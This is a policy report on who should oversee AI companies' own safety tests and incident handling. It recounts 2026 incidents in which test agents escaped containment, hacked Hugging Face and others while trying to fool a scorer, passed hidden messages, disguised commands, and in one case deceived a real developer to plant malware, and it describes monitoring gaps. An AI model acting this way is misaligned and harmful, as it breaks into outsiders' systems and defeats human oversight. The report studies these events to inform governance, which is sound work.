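# Public oversight of the safety tests and incident processes that AI companies run themselves

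## What developers test, how they handle incidents, and who could oversee them

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also decide when a test has gone wrong and whom to tell, within limits that California and the European Union have begun to set.

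In 2026, several of these tests reached the computer systems of organisations that had no part in them. An effect like this on people who never agreed to bear the risk is called a spillover. Spillovers raise the public policy question of who outside the company, if anyone, should set limits on the tests, check the results and hear about the failures.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves, usually by setting it tasks and scoring the results. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour or look for ways around its safeguards. Developers generally run both kinds of safety test under a safety framework, a written policy that names the risks the company tests for and the steps it will take when a model reaches a given threshold. The frameworks differ, but many share features listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit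 research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. These features include evaluations designed not to underestimate a model, timetables for testing, conditions for halting development, and some form of internal and external oversight.

### From training to the first tests

OpenAI has published enough about its procedure for an outsider to follow a model through it. The fullest text is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), though eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing a new version by August 2026. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

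In the research stage, a model learns first from text and then through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Many of those tasks involve writing and running programs, so the model is acting on computers before anyone has fully measured its abilities. Developers therefore rely on containment, the measures that keep a model from affecting anything outside the test or training run. OpenAI uses sandboxes (restricted software environments), virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company alone decides what to run at this stage, and it usually keeps the results internal. If containment fails, the owners of any computers the model can then reach are at risk. Containment failed on a small scale on 20 September 2026, when a model in training exploited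 a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

Developers then test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes during training. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved. OpenAI must have safeguards against severe harm in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and already during development if the model reaches Critical.

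OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. Staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a closer study. That study may include expert red-teaming, laboratory experiments or work by an outside evaluator. An outside evaluator is a person or organisation, independent of the developer's staff, that tests its models or examines its practices. OpenAI commits to outside testing only where it judges that a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

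All of this concerns very large-scale harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A test in which a model breaks into one company's servers falls far below that threshold, so the thresholds give little guidance on how much risk a test may impose on bystanders. OpenAI addresses lesser harms in other parts of its safety work.

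The developer also makes the first judgement about whether a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from its own evaluations that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its upcoming model, Astra, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company then said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release.

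### Why a realistic test can be hazardous

An evaluation is useful only if it shows what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore has its testers use the most powerful settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request. This is a safeguards-off test, in which the developer disables the refusals and filters that protect ordinary users so that it can measure the model's full ability. This makes sense because testers can't learn from a refusal what would happen if somebody found a way around it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since better techniques may later draw more out of the same model.

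A realistic test of hacking ability combines a capable model, reduced safeguards, and tools or a network to work on. Removing any of these makes the test less dangerous but also less informative. If the model can only answer questions, the test shows what it knows about intrusion but not whether it could carry one out. A simulated network can replace the real internet, but everyone else's safety then depends on keeping the two separate. Models may also perform differently when they recognise a test, which is known as sandbagging when it makes a safety result unreliable. This gives testers a reason to make the simulation as lifelike as they can.

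OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off in the tests that went wrong. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI described its safeguards as "intentionally not enabled" in the evaluation from which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In tests that reached three outside companies, Anthropic ran its Claude models without the monitoring and filters it applies to public versions. The purpose of the test explains why a developer would remove refusals and blocking filters, but it gives much less reason to remove monitoring that only watches the model and raises an alarm.

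Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI whom Gioino quotes, concludes from the incidents that the evaluations developers publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which the models have run. He calls the missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in some incidents but does not tie them to a specific one.

### Tests by contractors and government bodies

Developers also hire outside firms to build and run tests. Irregular, a private company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for several frontier developers, is the most relevant to the events of 2026. The developer commissions the test and supplies the model, the contractor builds the test environment, and the public sees only what either chooses to publish. It can be unclear which of them is responsible for containment. Meta attributed a break-in by one of its models to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the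 model internet access (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*). Anthropic described a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left machines open to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

Two public bodies also test models before release: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government. Brundage and colleagues credit this testing with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. They also warn that, in outside assessment generally, developers grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially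 influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the results are published.

### Internal deployment and the decision to release

A company's own staff often use a model before the public can. This is called internal deployment, and it also includes the use of models that are never released. It can carry more risk than a test because the model does real work. IT之家 reported that OpenAI employees can give an internally deployed model access to more of the internet and to the company's messaging system, code and internal infrastructure. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, notes that the internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from a public product, and that some employees or other AI systems in the company may have privileged access to it.

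OpenAI's framework covers part of this activity. It applies to agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) that only employees use, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. It also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with High cyber ability before large-scale internal use. But the company decides whether those conditions hold, and outsiders have no product to examine. For this reason, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

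For an external release, OpenAI staff write a second report, on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can accept the remaining risk or act without the group. Company leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. A safety committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The *Preparedness Framework* gives no vote to anyone outside OpenAI's structure. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. For major releases, the company publishes the scope of its testing, its evaluations and its reasons for going ahead, redacting what it thinks it must to protect safety or intellectual property.

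OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must say so publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.

### What happens when something goes wrong

An incident process is the set of steps a developer takes to detect an unwanted event, stop it, grade its seriousness and decide whom to tell. OpenAI rebuilt much of its incident process after July 2026, when, by the company's account, its monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing to Hugging Face.

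Detection now starts with classifiers, small programs that read a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. Automated investigators then check anything suspicious by examining the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, which must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. According to IT之家, a central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model can do a lot in half an hour, so how soon the alarm goes off matters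 more than the stopping time.

Next, the developer grades the incident, and some grades can trigger a legal duty to report it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit emerging legal requirements, refers to two such categories, "serious incidents" and "critical safety incidents". The developer holds the logs, so in practice it is the first to decide whether an event belongs in either.

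Disclosure has been uneven. *Safety Systems*, a list of OpenAI's publications, records that the company has adopted a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and issued six initial reports with it. But there was no common timetable for disclosing the incidents at Irregular. The firm told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July about what it described as a single issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the four companies then disclosed it separately, Google last. In early August Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the problem had affected any other clients. The owner of a damaged system may therefore have to rely on its own logs, or on voluntary disclosure by a company that has reasons to delay.

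### Four answers to the question of oversight

Proposals for who should govern all this fall into four groups.

One option is self-governance, in which a company writes the rules, applies them and judges its own compliance, usually promising to publish enough for others to hold it to account. Supporters stress that the developer knows its models best and can change its rules quickly.

Another option is to use government-licensed private verifiers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs) in US bills. They would assess developers against agreed standards, with access to non-public information, and the government would supervise the verifiers rather than each test. The appeal is that assessments would be independent without the government needing to match the industry's technical staff.

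Advocates of direct regulation want a public authority to make binding rules, inspect companies, order changes and impose penalties. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has called for a central federal authority of this kind in the United States. It also wants government or government-accredited auditors to be able to prohibit a release.

Courts and insurers would influence developers mainly through the cost of harm. An injured outsider could sue the developer, and an insurer that expected to pay the damages could demand precautions or charge careless developers more. For now, insurers apply little of this pressure, and Brundage and colleagues report that some exclude AI-related harms altogether.

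A government can combine these four, and most serious proposals do. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, supervised by a body that could withdraw their accreditation, to supplement a developer's internal checks and public regulation. They expect the audits to give insurers the information they need to offer coverage. The disagreement is mostly over which of the four should make the final decision when a developer wants to run a dangerous test or avoid disclosing one that failed.

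## Incidents in which safety tests affected outsiders

Supporters of all four answers cite the same incidents as evidence, and nearly all of these became public between July and October 2026. The largest began as a routine OpenAI test and ended inside Hugging Face's production systems. It is by far the best documented, because the victim, the developer and outside investigators each published an account.

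### The Hugging Face breach

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began a large run of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. With safeguards off, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an internal research model that it never intended to release. Redwood Research, an AI safety group whose researcher investigated the incident with METR, estimates that the internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

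OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them worked out how to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had a task with no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

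OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest list of what the agents reached. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and took full control of at least one machine. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

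Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. OpenAI found that agents had copied some private data into public Hugging Face repositories, partly in encrypted form. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

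According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. They also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so they had to use an openly downloadable model instead.

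The attack also affected outsiders other than Hugging Face. The agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched the attack from there. Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used credentials already exposed online to enter four accounts on four outside services. The models used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

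Accounts give different start dates because they count from different events. OpenAI counts from 8 July, when agents first reached the internet from the test environment. Fortune and the Reuters reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* use 9 July, the date of the earliest trace Hugging Face recovered (02:28 UTC). The agents were still outside Hugging Face's production systems that day. According to Dubach, who draws on Hugging Face's timeline, they entered those systems on 11 July and the company cut off their access on 13 July. The more useful starting point for judging how long Hugging Face waited for a warning is 11 July.

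### The warnings OpenAI missed

During training in May, two months before the test, OpenAI's models began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. By 26 May, some had used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach the wider network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

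A week later, the agents overloaded the service and it went down. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The first agents in the METR and Redwood data started at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and by 00:06 agents were on the internet again.

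Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company both missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. But OpenAI's responders had identified a message board on 27 June, eight days earlier. The company had the information it needed to keep the test switched off, but its incident process didn't get it to the people in charge. They treated the outage as a software flaw and patched it, although it was also evidence about how the models behaved.

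OpenAI also had a tool that might have alerted the company during the attack, but it had not used the tool in the test. In its Codex product, a second model can review risky actions before the first one carries them out. After the incident, OpenAI ran this reviewer on a sample of the agents' records, and in preliminary experiments it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

### Who found the breach and who told whom

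Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's alarm on 19 July concerned a different target, its own research systems, which agents were by then breaking into. OpenAI took the first steps to stop the test about five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside service. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models had likely played a role, and told the public on 21 July.

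Nine days therefore passed between the agents entering production and OpenAI giving notice. Nearly all of that delay came from OpenAI's failure to detect the attack, since it gave notice within a day of making the connection. But a smaller victim with no detection system of its own would have heard nothing until a week after the agents had finished. It might have waited even longer, because OpenAI confirmed the link partly from what Hugging Face had already worked out.

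The full account took another five weeks to become public. OpenAI's statement of 21 July described the breach but not the outage or the earlier alerts. Axios reported the outage on 6 August, and the technical report of 26 August added the alert of 27 June and the observations from May. Some of this delay would be normal in any investigation, since OpenAI's understanding was still changing, but its security team had known about the outage since 5 July.

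### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood to examine the agents' behaviour. The work was planned for two days, but OpenAI asked them back after they pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days at the company's offices over three visits. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it values at about $400,000.

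Wijk and colleagues' main contribution was to correct the explanation of why the attack happened. After reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, they concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test answers, and OpenAI's first statement gave the same explanation. But many of the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they hoped to find a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. If Wijk and colleagues are right about the motive, keeping answer keys away from outside companies would not have prevented the attack.

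OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how the company handled the incident. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the missed warnings, the part of the case that bears most directly on how well a company can police itself. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

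The records are also hard to verify. The investigators found that an agent had disguised the command it was running at least once in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different logs, but outsiders cannot check. There was also so much material that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several of its mistakes and expect they missed others.

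METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to determine whether a particular training run reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

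### Tests by Irregular and by the British government

Other disclosures followed OpenAI's. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during hacking exercises (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). The models' task was to find a secret on another machine in a fictional scenario, but the machines they entered were real. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs, a rate of about one per 47,000. A reviewer who checked one run in a hundred would probably have found none of them.

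Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. On 18 September, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, Google confirmed that Gemini had used guessed or publicly exposed passwords to enter the systems of three companies in May. The contractor Irregular was running the tests in all these cases.

The British case differs from the others because a public body ran the test. During the summer, the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. When its first attempts failed, the model targeted a real person who maintained code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It invented several identities to press this person to accept code containing malware. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 23 October. Its review found the model "very difficult to shift" from the attack,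 even after it had learned that it was dealing with real developers. The Associated Press reports attempts to plant the malware, but none that succeeded. Anthropic said its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

### Incidents that were not safety tests

Some events that people cite in this debate have little to do with safety testing. The clearest example occurred during OpenAI's training runs on 26 May, two months before the company's public disclosure. Agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally exposed, and used them to create a repository and set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. The loss of containment on 20 September, described in the previous section, also happened in training.

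The Philadelphia case is closer to internal use. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up sample tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a page belonging to the city's police, it submitted a form falsely suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to an officer. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October and said it was changing its training.

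In several cases involving governments, the public record does not show what the agents were supposed to be doing. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

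The next day, OpenAI reported that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including that of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It found that they had read public information and compromised nothing. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights office. It later reported failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada that resembled the activity it had attributed to OpenAI, but it could not confidently link them to the company. Altman described OpenAI's review of its agents' internet use in training and evaluation as "extensive and ongoing", so the company may find more incidents.

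The table combines OpenAI's technical report with the Associated Press timeline. A dash means that neither source gives the date the affected party learned of the incident.

| Developer | Activity | Who was affected | Harm shown | Who found it | Days until the affected party heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety test, July | Hugging Face | Entry to production systems; theft of credentials and private code; access to five customer datasets | Hugging Face; OpenAI identified its own models | 9 from entry to production |
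| OpenAI | Training, May | Hugging Face and six token holders | Unauthorised use of tokens to create a repository and a relay | OpenAI | — |
| Anthropic | Safety test by Irregular | Three organisations | Break-ins | Anthropic, from old test runs | — |
| Meta | Safety test by Irregular | One company | Break-in | Irregular alerted Meta in late July | — |
| Google | Safety test by Irregular, May | Three companies | Break-ins | Irregular alerted Google in late July | —; public after about four months |
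| Anthropic | Safety test by the UK AI Security Institute | A software maintainer | Deception and pressure; no successful malware reported | Anthropic's review describes it | — |
| OpenAI | Not specified, June | Australian Medicare statistics portal | Unauthorised entry; no personal data | Not specified | At most 98 |
| OpenAI suspected | Unknown, May and June | Library and Archives Canada | None; the attempts failed | Transluce | 123 and 111 |
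| Anthropic | Generating sample tasks, July | Philadelphia police | One false tip, marked as spam | Anthropic disclosed it | —; public after 83 |

### Shared contractors, late notice and a public tester

Three developers had break-ins during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. Together they reported seven victims, but Associated Press names none of them, so some could be the same organisation. Irregular says a single issue caused the break-ins. One mistake by a supplier can therefore affect several developers' tests, and a regulator or auditor who examined each developer separately could count it as several unrelated accidents. An advantage of a shared contractor is that it can warn all its clients as soon as it finds the fault, as Irregular did. Each developer then decided for itself when to tell the public.

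The record is weakest on when victims were notified. For most of the break-ins, the public knows only when the developer made an announcement. Anthropic did contact the three organisations affected in its case, and on 28 July OpenAI promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services. The available dates show that delay can arise at several stages. OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents were inside Hugging Face, and better monitoring would have helped there. Google had Irregular's warning for about seven weeks before it publicly confirmed the break-ins, so better monitoring would not have made it publish sooner. The Canadian government heard from Transluce roughly four months after the first attempt.

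The Mythos 5 case suggests that commercial pressure doesn't explain all of these failures. The AI Security Institute has no model to sell and no release date to meet, yet a model in its test still reached an outsider who had not agreed to take part. Realistic hacking tests seem to be risky whoever runs them. The case doesn't show that public testers are as careless as private ones, or that their incidents are equally serious, because it is a single incident with no reported break-in, and the account of it comes from the company whose model was being tested.

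### Established and feared harm

The established harm is mostly unauthorised access and the work of dealing with it. Agents entered other people's systems, took credentials and private code, misused accounts and tried to deceive at least one person. None of these reports describes an injury, a theft of money or the exposure of sensitive personal records. The largest known cost is the clean-up at Hugging Face, for which there is no public figure.

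On 13 July, an agent changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed that the company adopt the change. The proposal was closed before any of the code reached a released product. If the code had gone into production, the attack could have spread to Hugging Face's users. This near miss deserves more weight than a hypothetical scenario, but it should not be counted as damage.

Much of the alarm concerns what more capable models might do. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects criminals to use groups of agents in deliberate attacks. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, says it may be the last such warning. The strongest evidence for this view is that agents recognised that they were exceeding their task and carried on. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before deciding that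 the goal justified the risk. OpenAI also has reassuring evidence, at least for its public products. In a follow-up experiment, running the models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce their tendency to compromise computer infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

Others think the focus on rogue AI lets the companies off too lightly. The Associated Press notes that industry critics blame many of the events on the developers' poor security. Schneier, a security expert, asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed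 OpenAI had acted without malicious intent. Intent matters for a criminal charge, but it does not change the harm to Hugging Face, which had to rebuild its systems.

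## Why a developer may take too little care of outsiders

Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials because of a test it knew nothing about. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, meaning an effect of someone's decision on people who had no part in it, for which the decision-maker neither pays nor is paid. Factory smoke is the usual example. Harm to outsiders from a safety test is an externality to the extent that the developer does not compensate them.

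The economic case for public limits rests on the prediction that a company that bears only part of the losses from an accident will tend to spend too little on preventing it, meaning less than it would spend if it bore all of them. This can happen even if the company is neither reckless nor ill-intentioned.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer is about to run a hacking test (the figures are invented). With the usual containment, there is a 2% chance that the model gets out and causes a breach. Extra containment would cost $1 million and cut that chance to 0.2%. A breach would cost $100 million in total. The developer would bear 20% through repairs, compensation and lost business, and outsiders would bear the rest.

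The extra containment costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a breach by 1.8 percentage points, which prevents $1.8 million of harm on average. That makes it worth the cost to society. But the developer's share of the benefit is only $360,000, so it would lose $640,000 by paying for the containment, and it declines.

The developer would pay for the containment only if it bore more than about 56% of the harm ($1 million divided by $1.8 million). Without a rule, it would buy any equally effective containment that cost less than $360,000. Containment that cost more than $1.8 million would not be worth buying even counting everyone's losses. A public rule therefore helps only when the cost is between those two amounts, and a regulator who misjudges the costs could require precautions that aren't worth it.

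Undetected breaches widen the gap. Suppose the developer bears its 20% only when somebody traces the breach to it, which happens half the time. Its effective share falls to 10%, and the containment is now worth just $180,000 to it. Even a law that made developers pay for all the harm they cause would not make the containment worthwhile to a developer that expected to pay half the time, because it would spend $1 million to save an average of $900,000. In *CEJS Fellowship Summary*, a research summary on penalties for pollution, Wehrly gives the general principle that the expected total penalty should equal the total cost to society. If victims trace half of all breaches, the penalty for a traced breach therefore has to be twice the harm. Breaches in AI testing can go unnoticed, as Anthropic found its three break-ins only by searching through old test runs.

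The gap also affects how many tests a developer runs. Without the extra containment, each test has an expected harm of $2 million, of which the developer bears $400,000. It would therefore run a test worth $500,000 to itself even if the test had no value to anyone else.

### What changes when developers and regulators disagree about risk

In the example, everyone agrees on the chance of a breach, but real developers and regulators often disagree about risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses a mathematical model to work out the consequences of such disagreement. The paper concerns the release of a product rather than the containment of a test, so its conclusions need some adapting to apply here.

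The model has one developer, a population of N identical people and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its product to everyone or run a beta test, releasing it to a limited group to learn about its harms. In the second, it releases the product to everyone or withdraws it. Each user benefits from the product but also does a little harm to the whole population, for example by making fraud more common. Nobody knows at the start how large that harm is. A bigger beta test is more likely to reveal it, but also causes more of it in the meantime.

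The developer charges the highest price people will pay. Call this price v. It equals the benefit to a user, less any harm that users expect to suffer themselves. The developer's own exposure to the external harm is χ (the Greek letter chi), which is 0 if the developer is immune and 1 if it suffers as much as one ordinary household. Finally, let h be the harm that one more user is expected to do to each person, with one value for the developer's estimate and another for society's. The two release rules are then:

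- The developer releases to everyone at once if v is at least χ × h (developer's estimate).
- Society would want immediate release only if v is at least (N + χ) × h (society's estimate).

The rules differ in two ways. The developer leaves out N, the harm to everyone else, and it uses its own estimate of h, which Guerreiro and colleagues assume is never higher than society's. In an example that again uses invented numbers, a product sells for $50 and each user causes one-hundredth of a cent of harm to each of a million people. Each user then does about $100 of harm in total, twice the value of the product. But even a fully exposed developer counts only its own hundredth of a cent, so it releases the product.

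A developer that expects to suffer enough harm itself will run a beta test without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company limiting a release to learn about the risks. Under the theory, developers can take some care, but they will test on more people than society would choose and later release some products that society would withdraw.

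The textbook remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the company for the harm it causes to others. Court-awarded damages work similarly. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a charge equal to the actual harm solves the problem completely if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk.

Making the developer pay for harm fails when the developer is more optimistic, because it then expects a small bill. In the containment example, suppose the developer must pay the full $100 million for a breach but believes extra containment would cut the chance of one from 1% to 0.1%. It expects the containment to save $900,000 and cost $1 million, so it doesn't add it. OpenAI may have been in this position on 7 July, when it resumed cybersecurity tests in the belief that it had fixed the fault its agents had been exploiting. The prospect of a large bill might have made it check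 the fix more carefully, but if it was sure the fix worked, it had little reason to expect a bill.

A regulator could instead tax the developer before release, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm, so that the developer's optimism no longer lowers the amount it pays. If the tax is corrected for the harm the developer expects to suffer itself, it leads to the right decision in the second period, when the developer chooses between full release and withdrawal.

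The trouble comes in the first period. An optimistic developer expects the beta test to clear its product for sale, so it puts a higher value on running the test than the regulator does, and it tests on too many people. In the model, a test on m people produces useful information with probability (m/κ)^α. Here κ is the number of people needed to be certain of a result, and α, which is between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra testers help. The best size for a test is then

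m = κ × (α × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ,

where Λ is the expected future gain from learning, divided by the net cost today of adding one tester. If α is one half, the size of the test grows with the square of Λ. A developer that expects twice the future gain that the regulator does will therefore want to test on four times as many people, unless it reaches κ first.

A more elaborate tax could correct for this, but the regulator would need to know what the developer really believes, and the developer can lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is. Limited liability also causes over-testing, even when everyone agrees about the risk. If the tax is capped at the developer's revenue, the developer no longer pays for most of the harm that extra testers cause once the tax reaches that cap. For a harm of $100 million, the cap would matter little to the largest developers,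 but it could matter a great deal to a small developer or in a catastrophe.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control quantities instead of prices. In the first stage, it either allows full release or requires a beta test with a maximum number of users. In the second, it reviews the results and either approves the product or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because an optimistic developer will always want at least as many users as the limit allows. Guerreiro and colleagues also describe two tax schemes that would produce the same outcome, but both effectively work as limits. One takes at least all of the developer's revenue if it chooses anything other than the socially best number of users, and the other pays a subsidy large enough to make every developer choose that number.

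### How far the model applies to safety tests

The result depends on strong assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if the optimistic developer is right, their policy holds back a useful product. They assume that the regulator acts in the public interest and knows enough to set the right limit. In their model, everyone can see the results of the beta test, the developer can fully reverse a release, and there are no rival developers or other countries. They acknowledge that the model leaves out several practical dangers, including that dominant companies may capture the regulator and that compliance costs may stifle innovation.

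Harm in the economic model grows with the number of users, which is its most important mismatch with the events of 2026. A containment breach can happen when an AI model has no users, and its severity depends on what the AI model can do and reach. The developer in the economic model also cannot spend money to make a test safer, whereas this is the main decision in the containment example. An earlier version of the paper, also titled *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), counted red-teaming as a form of beta testing, but the 2026 version drops this and analyses beta testing alone. The public also doesn't see the results of most internal tests, so a regulator could not simply wait for them to appear.

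The finding about beliefs applies better here because it doesn't depend on users. A charge influences a developer only as far as the developer expects to pay it, whatever form the harm takes, but an enforced limit also applies to an overconfident developer.

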